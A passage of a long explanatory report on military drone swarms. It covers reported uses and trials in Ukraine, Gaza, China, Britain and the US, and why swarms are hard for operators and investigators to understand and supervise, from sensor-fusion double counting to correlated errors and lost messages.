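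In both systems, a person still looks at the video and picks the target. Alex Fink, Swarmer's chief executive, told the news agency AFP that his company does not want its systems to judge whether a target is relevant, and that people should remain in control (blue News, *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones*, 2026). As long as armies keep to that policy, the time a person needs to choose targets will limit how many drones one operator can use, however well the drones fly themselves.

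The argument for using large numbers of cheap drones has held up better, but it applies to drones in general. On 13 March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian attacks with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, which they said reached targets 20 kilometres deep and let Ukrainian troops advance quickly. The Straits Times adds that swarms may have played a role. Several hundred drones with a crew each could have had the same effect and would also fit the commentators' description.

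The Pentagon has drawn the same lesson and is buying cheap drones that do not swarm. In December 2025 it launched Drone Dominance, a purchasing competition on which it plans to spend $1 billion. By October 2026 it had ordered 14,000 drones from Neros Technologies and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). Once an operator selects a target, the Neros drone can fly to it autonomously, without relying on other drones.

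The cost advantage also lasts only while defences stay expensive. Perennial developed an interceptor drone, Merops, that Ukrainian forces use against Russian one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on impact. In China, the state arms company Norinco claims that its truck-mounted microwave weapon, the Hurricane 3000, can stop small drones and swarms at up to 3 kilometres (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026, *PLA Watch*). Such a weapon does not use up an expensive missile on every drone.

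Armed forces can also counter jamming without swarms. A fibre-optic drone receives commands and sends video through up to 20 kilometres of thin glass cable that it unreels behind it, so it has no radio link to jam. The Shrike 10 Fiber, one such drone that the London company Skycutter developed with Ukraine's SkyFall, scored 99.3 out of 100 in the first phase of Drone Dominance. The runner-up scored 87.5, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026), which attributes the gap to the cable. The programme's manager, Travis Metz, told a Senate committee that the scores reflected particular test missions and did not rank the best drones in the industry. Even so, soldiers with two hours of training flew the Shrike where radio-controlled competitors lost contact. The cable does not reduce the number of pilots needed, and it can snag or break.

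Neros offers a third solution, a drone that completes its attack alone if jamming cuts the link during the last stretch. Neither the cable nor this kind of guidance requires communication between drones, but most swarms depend on it. Drones usually share data through a mesh network, in which each one relays messages for the others, and these networks become harder to run as the group grows. Mainly for that reason, some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away. Even a swarm that can operate without a link to its operator may therefore be vulnerable through the links among its drones, the weakness that Arquilla and Ronfeldt identified in 2000.

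Russia's V2U attack drones use wing colours to coordinate without radio. Each drone has wings of a different colour, and the colours set an order. Red, for example, could stand for the most important target and orange for the next. If a drone sees the one ahead of it miss, it attacks that target itself. This is the silent coordination that Scharre described, and radio jamming cannot disrupt it. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may act out of turn and lead those behind it to do the same, so a patch of smoke could presumably change which drone hits which target.

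The evidence that swarms can keep working after losing drones comes mostly from the companies that sell them. The American company Auterion has supplied Ukraine with tens of thousands of its Skynode kits, which add autonomous navigation and target tracking to ordinary drones. Auterion's head, Lorenz Meier, says that its Nemyx software shares targets among the drones in order of priority, and that if one drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target. Ukrainian forces may already be using Nemyx, but The Straits Times could not say for certain.

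Distributed sensing is the argument for swarms that evidence from the war supports least. In Swarmer's usual group of three, one drone scouts and the other two carry bombs, so the operator sees the target from a single viewpoint.

Some people in the Ukrainian drone industry doubt that swarms deserve the attention. At a conference in Lviv in 2026, the head of The Fourth Law, a company that automates drones, called them "completely overrated" and said people liked them because they made a good science-fiction story. He compared the fixation on swarms to judging Microsoft Word by one of its options. He wants full autonomy on a massive scale instead, with huge numbers of drones that take off, navigate, find targets and attack by themselves. He has a stake in the argument because he sells that kind of autonomy, but his point fits the evidence from Ukraine, where better navigation and guidance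 on each drone have produced most of the benefits and cooperation between drones has so far added little measurable benefit. However, he is no more cautious than the swarm companies. Independent drones that chose their own targets would each be easier to understand, but they would remove the human decision that Fink says he wants to keep.

### From Perdix to Gaza

The best-documented large test took place in October 2016 at China Lake, California, when three F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix drones. The drones had a wingspan of about 30 centimetres and left the jets at six-tenths of the speed of sound, through dispensers that normally eject flares. The Department of Defense announced that the drones had made collective decisions, adapted their formation and "healed" it, meaning they closed up when drones left the group. William Roper, who directed the office responsible, said the swarm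 had no leader and that its members shared "one distributed brain".

The tasks were simple. According to International Business Times' *Military Drones*, the group went to hover over a target three times and then formed a circle 100 metres wide. The Perdix drones attacked nothing and did not have to find anything hidden. The test showed that a hundred cheap drones could survive a violent launch and organise themselves in the air, but not that they could do so against an enemy who jammed them. Roper stressed at the time that humans would always be in the loop.

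In the following years DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran exercises called OFFSET, in which single operators supervised large groups of drones and ground robots. The first widely reported use in combat was during the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, when a company of Israeli paratroopers flew small groups of quadcopters, made by the Israeli firm Elbit Systems, to find rocket and mortar launch sites. The paratroopers' commander said they had flown more than 30 sorties with "drone swarms".

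Accounts differ on what the quadcopters did. In the one UAS Vision reprinted, each drone watched its own patch of ground, and other armed aircraft or ground units attacked whatever the drones detected. Defense Update, a trade publication, says the swarms did everything from finding targets to striking them and assessing the damage, but adds that soldiers assessed the targets at the company's command post. Israel had also connected the drones to a command system that combined their video with intercepted communications and other intelligence. In both accounts, people or other systems combined the information.

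The drones may not have coordinated with one another at all. A planner can assign each of a dozen quadcopters its own area before take-off, and The Straits Times notes that nobody outside has established how these ones communicated. Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone expert, questioned media reports that this was the first attack by a drone swarm. He defines a swarm as several aircraft flying together on a mission, which would include light shows. He also described a kind of swarm in which one of the smarter drones sends five others to one street and five to another, without the operator necessarily knowing in real time. Having a leader drone therefore leaves the operator no better informed than a leaderless swarm would.

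### How much has Ukraine used swarms?

Ukrainian officials and companies give different accounts of whether swarms are already in use. In February 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation and now defence minister, said that a dozen companies were working on swarms and that the first should enter service by the end of the year. In May 2026 Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's AI centre, said that swarms were "in the test phase". Andriy Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief, said that projects existed but were not yet large-scale. In the same blue News article, however, Fink said that Ukrainian forces had used his company's swarm technology in combat since April 2024.

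These statements can all be true if the officials mean large autonomous groups and Fink means any mission in which a few drones coordinate. The published figures are ambiguous in the same way. The Cipher Brief, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Swarmer's software had been used in combat more than 100 times, with three to eight drones each time. In November 2026, Swarmer (2026) claimed that its software had supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, about a thousand times as many. Growth may explain part of the difference, but a flight by a single drone that used the software to navigate could also count as a "supported" mission. The company did not say how many of the 100,000 missions involved cooperation between drones.

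Swarmer's revenue was $25,554 in the third quarter of 2026, and Interfax-Ukraine's *Swarmer completes acquisition of Ukrainian drone maker Vataga Drone’s intellectual property* gives $310,000 for the whole of 2025. Sales this low don't independently support the claim of wide use, but they don't disprove it either, because a company can supply an army at war for very little money. Swarmer also has a reason to impress investors, since it listed on Nasdaq in March 2026.

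The company says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones, several times larger than the groups it has sent into combat. Auterion's best-known demonstration was also small. In January 2026 the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) released a video from a programme called Swarm Forge, in which an operator selected targets and several drones running Nemyx then hit them in quick succession.

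### Chinese claims and British trials

The largest recent claims come from China. On 20 January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV reported on tests at the Chinese military's National University of Defence Technology and said that one person could control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles at once. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) summarises the broadcast. Different drones would scout, jam the enemy, act as decoys or attack, and each could switch roles. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, said that every drone carried its own algorithm and that the drones divided the work through "autonomous negotiation". He said they could still plan their own routes and search an area together under jamming.

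If this is accurate, the design is much closer to a true swarm than anything publicly known to have fought in Ukraine. But the broadcast described what one soldier could do, while its footage showed researchers following several drones on a screen. That does not establish that one person ran a flight of 200, or what that person had to decide. The footage also does not show who chooses the targets. Morris and colleagues, who study the Chinese military at the Asia Society, think it is more important that drone warfare, which used to appear in one-off exercises, has become a regular part of the army's yearly training.

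A second claim comes from the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a large state company. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) describes a state television video in which the company's engineers say that one person can control 96 drones, and that the drones can complete the mission together "even with zero signal". But without a signal, that person could not call the drones back. Hosford thinks similar announcements by China's civilian drone firms make the claim somewhat more credible. Those firms are also selling drones, though, and some are probably seeking military contracts.

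Britain has published smaller numbers and more detail about its trials. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has given the British Army a test bed of eight drones, which the army experimented with for eight weeks in 2026. Two industry groups supplied competing versions, one led by Saab-owned BlueBear and the other by the American firm Applied Intuition. The army wants to learn how groups of drones could help forward troops, especially with reconnaissance, and has planned more trials for 2026 and 2027. Dstl has not described how the eight drones divide their work.

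British definitions are also looser than the usual one in robotics. Brigadier Kieran Sheldon, who heads capability plans at Army Headquarters, describes true swarms as robots "commanded as collaborative groups", which covers how people give orders but not how the robots make decisions. The government's Defence Investment Plan promises "AI-enabled swarms". RUSI's commentary on the plan, *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, defines a swarm as the software and hardware that let one operator control several platforms, which would include a system where a central computer steers every drone.

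By that standard, Britain has had something like a swarm for more than 20 years. Its Brimstone anti-tank missiles can fly in a salvo in which the first attacks the most important target, the second the next most important, and so on. The missiles do not need to communicate to divide up the targets, because each missile's place in the salvo determines its target.

### The Orchestrator challenge

The American effort most relevant to transparency is a software competition. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Prizes could total $100 million. Competitors must build a program that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of drones, boats and other uncrewed vehicles, including models not designed to work together.

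The competition runs in rounds, and a company that fails a round drops out. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators test the entries live to see whether they reduce the operator's workload and can handle different kinds of vehicle. The early plan was for the challenge to take six months, but on 19 November, ten months after the launch, the Department of War said only that it would publish the results once the challenge was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many vehicles one person managed to direct, or how well.

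The operator is supposed to give orders by voice, text or touch instead of working through menus. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the warfare group at the time, wanted commanders to state in plain language the effect they wanted and its limits, timing and priorities. The Defense Innovation Unit added that operators should keep a clear understanding of what the system was doing and why. This requirement in a weapon programme's specification is unusually close to a demand for transparency.

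The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition*, a Bloomberg report, says at least two of the successful bids included an OpenAI language model, the kind of technology behind chatbots. People familiar with the plans said the model would only turn a commander's spoken words into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. An OpenAI spokesperson called the company's involvement cursory and said two of its partners had chosen to use its open-source model.

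According to a document from one bid, Applied Intuition, which also leads one of the British groups, would provide the operator's interface and some of the digital commands. Noda AI would provide the "orchestration" software that controls the drones, and Sierra Nevada Corporation would integrate the system. A diagram placed OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machines.

That position is safer for some orders than for others. The Pentagon's example, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" (a USV is an uncrewed boat), specifies a vehicle, a distance and a direction, so a translation is either right or wrong. An order of the kind Donovan described, such as "keep the enemy out of the bay but stay clear of the fishing boats", has no single correct translation. Some part of the system has to decide how far "clear" is and which boats are fishing. If the language model does this, its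 translation includes decisions about the mission, and perhaps about who is at risk.

Some defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should be used only for translation and not to control the drones' behaviour. Several people were concerned about a model turning speech into operational decisions with no human in the loop. Language models sometimes produce confident output with no basis in fact. A program could show the operator its reading of an order and wait for confirmation, which would catch many mistakes but add a few seconds. It could also store the spoken words beside the resulting instructions. Without both safeguards, an investigator could not tell whether a boat went to the wrong place because the commander misspoke, the model mistranslated the order or the boats failed to follow the instructions.

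The later rounds go beyond moving boats. The Pentagon's description of the competition mentions "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", but does not require decentralised control. Software that turns unrelated vehicles into one unit could well assign every task from a single program, as the word "orchestrator" suggests. A commander who spoke to it might not notice whether control was centralised or decentralised.

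### How many of these are swarms?

| System | Number of craft | Tested or used in combat | What the drones decide among themselves | Who selects targets | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix (US, 2016) | 103 | Tested | Formation, and how to adapt when drones join or leave | No attack took place | Department of Defense |
| Israeli quadcopters (Gaza, 2021) | Small groups | Combat | Not established | Apparently soldiers at a command post | Unit commander and trade press |
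| Swarmer (Ukraine) | Usually 3, up to 8 reported; 25 in tests | Combat | When each bomber attacks | Operator | The company and press reports |
| Pasika (Ukraine) | Not published | Combat | Little beyond flying to an area and waiting there | Operator | The company and a soldier who uses it |
| Nemyx (US) | Several | Tested; possibly combat | Who attacks which target, and who replaces a lost drone | Operator | The Straits Times, citing Auterion |
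| V2U (Russia) | Not published | Combat | Whether to take over a target that another drone missed | Not established | The Straits Times |
| Defence university swarm (China) | Over 200 | Tested | Division of roles, routes and search areas | Not stated | Chinese state television |
| China Electronics Technology Group swarm | 96 | Demonstrated on state television | How to finish the mission without a signal | Not stated | The company's engineers |
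| Army test bed (Britain) | 8 | Tested | Not published | Not published; the role is reconnaissance | Dstl |
| Orchestrator entries (US) | Not published | Live tests, results pending | Not published | Not published | Department of War |

Nearly everything in the table would count as a swarm under RUSI's definition. The five criteria that robotics researchers use are much harder to meet, especially local communication and the absence of a central controller.

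Among the systems with a documented flight, Perdix comes closest to being a swarm. It had enough drones and, according to Roper, no leader. But he also said that every Perdix communicated with every other, which for 103 drones would mean 5,253 pairs rather than local communication. He may have meant that messages travelled from neighbour to neighbour. The Department of Defense did not publish enough detail to show which was the case, and it did not test the drones under attack.

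The two Chinese systems could meet every criterion if they work as their makers describe, but video would not be enough to confirm this, because scripted drones could look the same as a true swarm. An article in War on the Rocks, which applies a strict test, gives the hypothetical example of 500 drones flying synchronized, scripted formations under one operator, each able to avoid collisions and pick a nearby enemy. The article does not count these as a swarm, because a true swarm adapts as a group without a controller, a leader or a script.

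The systems used in combat fall short of the definition of a swarm in different ways. Swarmer's bombers divide an attack among themselves, but only experts with the loosest definitions would count three to eight drones as a swarm. Pasika's drones mostly wait side by side for an operator. The V2U has no controller and relies entirely on what each drone can see. It therefore meets the local and decentralised parts of the definition better than more sophisticated systems do, but its drones cooperate only by taking turns. The public evidence on Gaza does not show any cooperation between drones.

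No publicly documented use in combat has clearly involved a swarm in the strict sense. In the best-documented cases, the groups were small enough for an operator to keep track of each drone, and a person picked the target. So far, armies have learned little from combat about supervising the hundreds of drones that their planners have in mind.

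## Why is a swarm harder to understand than a single robot?

A single robot keeps its goal, sensor readings and program in one machine, so if it turns east, an engineer knows where to look for the reason. In a swarm, the goal belongs to the group, but each robot acts on its own partial view. If twelve drones in a swarm of a hundred turn east, the explanation may involve one drone's camera image, an estimate that a second drone relayed and the movements of ten neighbours, and no single place holds all of this information.

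### One goal, separate sensors

Halpern and Moses (1990) noted in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that designers usually state the task of a distributed system in terms of what the whole system should do, although each processor can act only on its local information. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) modeled this situation mathematically in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. At each step, every robot receives its own observation, which the others don't see, and chooses an action based on the observations it has received so far. Their combined actions determine what happens next and how much reward the group shares.

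Suppose two drones are watching a building, and their task requires one to follow any vehicle that leaves while the other stays. Drone A sees a truck drive off. Whether A should follow depends on whether drone B also saw the truck, which A's camera cannot show. If A stays because it was programmed on the assumption that B would go, A's log will show that it saw the truck leave and did nothing. To understand why A stayed, someone reading its log would also need B's log and the rule that divides the work between them.

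Bernstein and colleagues proved that when robots make separate observations, even if there are only two of them, no algorithm can find the best joint plan for every problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists suspect that the same is true of a single robot with incomplete information, but they have not proved it. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that planning for several robots is harder because a robot's own observations usually reveal too little about the others.

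The proof is about finding plans rather than explaining them, and it covers the worst case, so some swarm tasks may be easy. But it still makes one kind of explanation harder to give. An engineer can sometimes justify a single robot's action by showing that the robot had no better option given its evidence. Swarm designers often have to settle for rules that work well enough, in which case they cannot justify a drone's contribution to the group this way.

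Halpern and Moses also describe "distributed knowledge". A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know the fact, even if no member knows it. Imagine that one drone sees a van collecting people from a house, and another tracked the same van from a hospital an hour earlier. Someone with both records would know that the van had come from the hospital to collect people, but neither drone has both. If an investigator later asks whether the swarm knew this, the answer is yes in the sense of distributed knowledge, even though no individual drone knew it.

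### When one sighting counts as three

Drones can make up for their partial views by sharing what they find. Software then combines several sensors' reports into one estimate, a process called sensor fusion. But this estimate does not normally show how many separate observations went into it.

Suppose the odds that an object is a target are 1 to 20 before any drone has looked at it. A detection multiplies the odds by 4, because the sensor is four times as likely to report a target when there is one as when there isn't. Three independent detections multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The odds are then 64 to 20, a probability of 76%.

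Now suppose only drone A detects the object. It sends its estimate to B and C, which include it in their own estimates and send those back. If A's software treats the two replies as new detections, it also multiplies the odds by 64 and gets 76%. It should multiply by 4 only once, which gives odds of 4 to 20 and a probability of 17%. An operator who sees "76%" cannot tell whether three drones detected the object or only one did. If the software flags objects above 70% as likely targets, it will flag this one based on a single doubtful detection.

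A robot in a swarm may count the same data twice when data it sent earlier circulates back to it. Engineers call this double counting or rumour propagation, and *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a key challenge in decentralised fusion. Two streams of measurements may also overlap because they rely on the same map or the same starting assumptions, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Software that treats the streams as independent then becomes overconfident.

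In *Belief sharing*, Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that searched for an object and told one another where they believed it was. In one simulation, two agents started with a weak belief that the object was in one of two places. Restricted movement kept them from gathering more evidence, but their confidence kept rising because each treated the other's belief as a new observation. In another, four agents started with a strong belief in the wrong location. All four eventually went there and repeatedly failed to see the object, but the others' beliefs outweighed what each agent observed.

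Both problems disappeared when the agents shared what their latest observations implied instead of their overall beliefs. But the two methods found the object about equally often when Çatal and colleagues tried every combination of starting positions and object locations, so a test that counted only successful searches would have missed the flaw.

Robots can also avoid double counting by identifying the information they have in common and removing it before they combine their estimates. *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* (2020) notes that this usually takes a lot of computing. It also requires a record of what each robot has already heard, which is hard to keep when robots are only occasionally in contact.

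A common alternative, covariance intersection, treats the overlap between estimates as unknown. Suppose two drones estimate a vehicle's position, each with a typical error of 10 metres. If their errors are independent, combining the estimates reduces the typical error to about 7 metres. If one drone is only repeating the other's estimate, the error stays at 10 metres. Covariance intersection averages the precision of the two estimates instead of adding it, so it gives an error of 10 metres in both cases. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) uses it to combine several drones' position estimates for objects at sea.

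Funk and colleagues point out that this caution often leads the method to overstate the uncertainty. In *Multi-robot Learning-based Informative Path Planning Using Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process Kalman Filter* (2026), robots that map an area together use a version that also gives less weight to a robot's information about places that only that robot has seen. The fused estimate is less likely to understate the uncertainty, but the operator still cannot tell from it which drone saw what.

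### When the same flaw fools every drone

Software that never counts a report twice can still go wrong if the drones make the same mistake. Suppose five drones look at a harmless object, each has a 10% chance of calling it a target, and the swarm goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, at least three of the five will be wrong in about 0.9% of cases. If a shared flaw causes all five to make the same error, the majority will be wrong in 10% of cases, the same rate as for a single drone.

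Errors in real swarms will probably be partly shared and partly independent. If a shared flaw fools all five drones in 5% of cases, and independent errors raise each drone's total false alarm rate to 10%, the majority will be wrong in about 5.1% of cases. That is nearly six times the rate if all errors were independent. Tests of individual drones would not reveal the difference, because each drone is equally accurate in both cases.

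Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for how much correlated reports are worth. It applies to measurements with normally distributed errors of the same typical size:

equivalent number of independent reports = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *k* is the number of reports and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. A hundred drones give about as much information as nine independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and about as much as two if it is 0.5. At 0.5, adding more drones hardly helps.

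It would also be wrong to count every related report as a mere copy. Shao and colleagues calculated that three agreeing yes-or-no reports from one source, each correct 65% of the time, are worth 1.7 independent reports if the correlation is 0.3, and 1.3 if it is 0.6. They also told four language models to count each source only once. Two followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their answers became less accurate when the reports were in fact independent. The right correction depends on the correlation, which the operator of a swarm rarely knows.

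Robots' errors can be correlated just because the robots look at the same place. *Optimization of Collective Bayesian Decision-Making in a Swarm of Miniaturized Vibration-Sensing Robots* (2024) cites earlier research in which spatially correlated samples made collective decisions less accurate, while longer gaps between observations made them more accurate. Armed drones may also carry the same camera model and recognition software. An unusual shadow or a decoy that fools one drone is then likely to fool others, especially if they view it from similar angles. An operator who sees five drones agree would need to know whether they could have made different mistakes before treating their agreement as strong evidence.

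### Late and missing messages

Information can also be out of date by the time it arrives. With the 0.4-second delay that was typical of the 2014 Budapest flights, a drone flying at 15 metres per second is 6 metres past its reported position. If a message passed through a chain of drones and took five times as long, the gap would be 30 metres. An operator's map that combined new and old positions could show an arrangement that the swarm never had. An investigator might find that a drone swerved to avoid a neighbour that had already moved away.

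Lost messages cause a deeper problem, which computer scientists illustrate with two generals. The generals are camped on separate hills and will win only if they attack together. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn but will not attack without knowing that B received the proposal, so B sends a confirmation. But B cannot be sure that the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm it, and so on.

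No number of confirmations is enough. Suppose a plan worked with some minimum number of delivered messages. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Because the generals always attack together, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption of a minimum. Zero messages cannot work either, because B would never hear of the plan. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), Jim Gray formalised the problem in 1978, and it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

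Halpern and Moses generalised the result. The generals need common knowledge of the attack, which means that both know about it, both know that both know, and so on without end. Communication cannot produce common knowledge if messages may be lost. This rules out certainty, but robots can still coordinate usefully. Halpern and Moses describe weaker kinds of group knowledge that real systems can reach, and engineers can accept a small risk that one robot acts alone.

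When an operator recalls a swarm and a drone does not confirm the order, either the order or the confirmation may have been lost. A single remotely piloted drone has this problem too, but it has only one link. In a swarm, some drones may turn back while others continue, and each drone reacts to what its neighbours do. A drone that has received the recall may have to swerve around one that has not, and from the ground this could look like a fault or a failure to follow the order.

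### Does emergence depend on the observer?

Even with perfect communication, some group patterns would be hard to foresee. *Scale-free correlations in bird flocks* (2009) measured the positions and velocities of individual starlings in large flocks. It found that the distance over which changes in the birds' velocities were correlated grew with the size of the flock, and concluded that a change in one bird's behaviour affects all the others, however large the group. *Marginal speed confinement resolves the conflict between correlation and control* (2021) confirms the long-range correlations in speed but rejects the explanation that flocks are close to a tipping point between order and disorder, because starling flocks are too orderly. Robot swarms may not behave like starlings, but if one did, an investigator could not explain a turn by examining only a few drones.

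Researchers disagree about whether emergent behaviour is a property of the group or a reflection of what the observer does not know. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, imagine six agents evenly spaced around a circle and moving along it at the same speed. Several mechanisms could produce identical paths:

- The six are parts of one rotating object, like seats on a merry-go-round.
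- They are separate but follow fixed paths, without reacting to one another.
- Each turns one way if it sees another agent ahead and the other way if it does not.
- Each runs a controller that makes it circle a target and keep its distance from its neighbours.

Vega and Nowzari see no emergence in the merry-go-round and only trivial emergence in the fixed paths. In the other two cases, the agents form the circle by reacting to one another, as people usually expect of a swarm. Someone who sees only the movement cannot tell which mechanism produces it, so two observers with different background knowledge can disagree about whether any emergence has occurred.

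The mechanism would matter as soon as something changed. If an enemy shot down one of six circling drones, the other five would leave a gap if they flew on fixed paths, but close it if they had a spacing controller. Under the simple turning rule, the drone behind the gap might no longer see a neighbour and so turn the other way. An operator who had watched them circle for an hour could not tell from that which of these would happen.

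*Emergence is coupled to scope, not level* (Ryan, 2006) argues that only some emergence depends on the observer. A pattern may seem new because the observer has not worked out how the details produce it. Ryan regards this as a limitation of the observer that disappears with better understanding. A swarm's turn that surprises its operator may not surprise its programmer. But some properties belong to a whole and to none of its parts, however closely anyone looks. One of his examples is a Möbius strip, a loop with a twist that gives it only one side. Removing a section leaves an ordinary strip with two sides.

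A ring of just enough drones to surround a building seems to have a property of this second kind, because removing any drone would leave a gap. Whether the building is surrounded does not depend on who is looking. Vega and Nowzari's argument does not contradict this, because it is mainly about how a pattern came about. Knowing the software better can make a swarm less surprising, but inspecting the drones one at a time would not reveal whether the ring is closed.

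### What learned policies add

Nobody can read a learned policy the way an engineer reads a written rule. Jin and colleagues point out that such policies also reveal little about why a collective pattern appears or why the group changes from one pattern to another.

A single robot controlled by a neural network is already hard to explain, and a swarm is harder because its robots also react to each other. An engineer might establish that drone 7 turned because its network responded to a turn by drone 6. But drone 6 may have turned because its own copy of the network responded to drones 4 and 5. A method that explains one network's output explains only one of these reactions, so the engineer would have to repeat it for each drone and moment that mattered.

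Drones that run identical copies of a network are also more likely to make the same errors. If training has left the network with a blind spot, every drone has it. Giving the drones different networks could make their errors more independent, but engineers would then have to examine several opaque networks instead of one.

### What swarm experts ask about

Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, asked people who work on swarms what they would want explained. They recruited participants through two research mailing lists and kept the answers of 26 who had at least a year's experience in swarm robotics. About 62% had between one and five years. The online questionnaire described a swarm of drones that searches for survivors after a hurricane. In one failure, the swarm suddenly stops on its way to the search area, and in another, it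 fails to find all the casualties. Participants suggested explanations and wrote the questions they would ask to find the fault. The researchers sorted the answers into six categories and counted how often each appeared.

| Category | What it concerns | Explanations | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Whether the robots agreed, and how many | 24 | 18 |
| Path planning | The chosen route, obstacles and charging stops | 22 | 14 |
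| Communication | Whether information reached the robots accurately and in time | 19 | 6 |
| Hardware | Sensors and other equipment | 16 | 5 |
| Scheduling | Which robots had which task | 14 | 8 |
| Architecture and design | Choices made before the flight, such as training and swarm size | 5 | 6 |

Of the 100 explanations, 43 concerned consensus or communication, which an engineer could not assess by examining one robot. The counts are of mentions, not people, so a participant who gave many explanations could skew them. The failures were also imaginary, so nobody could check which explanations were correct. Still, participants gave different explanations that all fit what an observer would have seen. They suggested that the swarm had stopped to charge its batteries, that it was avoiding obstacles and that faster robots were waiting for slower ones.

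One participant asked, "How many robots detected the casualties?", a number that a fused estimate can hide. Another asked what percentage of the robots agreed. That percentage could mislead an operator if most of the robots had adopted one robot's report, so a useful answer would also include the number of independent sightings.

Participants in a study by Naiseh and colleagues described three difficulties with explaining swarms. Explanations can interfere with the task because they take computing power and an operator's attention in an emergency. They become more complicated as the number of robots grows. They may also be unsound, meaning they do not match the swarm's true state, because information is missing or out of date. One participant thought it might be better not to show an operator an outdated explanation.

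The paper states that adding robots makes it exponentially more complex to generate explanations. This is the participants' opinion, and the survey did not measure it. Whether it is right depends on what one counts. If each robot communicates with six neighbours, doubling the number of robots only doubles the number of links. If every robot communicates with every other, 10 robots have 45 links and 100 have 4,950, which is rapid but not exponential growth. The number of possible combinations of robot states does grow exponentially, but an explanation of one event need not cover them all. To find out how the difficulty grows in practice, researchers would have to explain the same kinds of event in swarms of different sizes and compare the time, computing power and accuracy.

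### Is a swarm as easy to understand as a gas?

Perhaps nobody needs to follow the individual robots. A driver can predict that a tyre's pressure will rise on a hot day without knowing where any molecule is. Similarly, Jin and colleagues use equations that describe how densely robots occupy each part of an area and how this density changes. Density may be all an operator needs to answer a question such as "Will the swarm cover the valley?"

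Averages describe a swarm less precisely than they describe a gas, partly because a swarm has far fewer members. If a hundred drones move independently and at random over an area, the number in the western half will average 50 and typically differ from that by about 5, or 10%. For a gas with 10²⁰ molecules, the typical difference is about one part in ten billion.

Drones in a swarm do not move independently either. The formula for correlated reports also describes how well random differences between drones average out. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred drones average out only about as well as nine independent ones, and the typical difference rises from 5 drones to more than 16. Ryan argues that independent components cannot produce emergent properties. The robots' influence on one another makes a swarm useful, but it is also largely why a swarm is harder to describe in bulk than a gas,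 whose molecules have little influence on one another.

The more serious problem for a weapon is that individual outcomes matter. Suppose each of a hundred drones has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong object, so that a mission has one wrong attack on average. If the errors are independent, about 63% of missions will include at least one. If the errors all come from a shared flaw that makes the drones fail together, 99 missions out of 100 will have no wrong attacks, and in the other one all hundred drones will attack the wrong objects. Both swarms are 99% accurate, so a commander who knew only that figure could not tell which pattern of errors to expect.

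Understanding a swarm in aggregate is enough if people would accept anything a single drone might do within known limits. The Perdix planners, for example, did not need to care about each drone's path inside the box of airspace as long as other aircraft stayed out of it. The same reasoning could work for unarmed scouts, decoys or jammers. It might even work for an attack on a group of warships far from any other vessel, since it would matter little which drone hit which ship. But the limits would have to hold for every drone, not just on average, because one armed drone that strayed towards a passenger ferry could cause a disaster without noticeably changing the swarm's density.

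A map that shows twelve drones above a town street looks the same whether they are about to attack a military truck or the ambulance behind it. An operator could use the map to manage the swarm's overall movement, but would also need to know, for each target, what the drones had observed and how many had observed it independently.

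## How well can people supervise a swarm?

An operator who sees twelve drones gather above a street may have only seconds to decide whether to stop them. Experiments on operators usually measure whether the person and the robots complete a task, how long they take, how hard the operator works and how well the operator understands the situation. This understanding, called situational awareness, includes noticing what the robots are doing, grasping what it means and predicting what they will do next. Researchers test it by interrupting operators with questions. To measure workload, many use NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire about factors such as mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

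### Eight hundred drones on one screen

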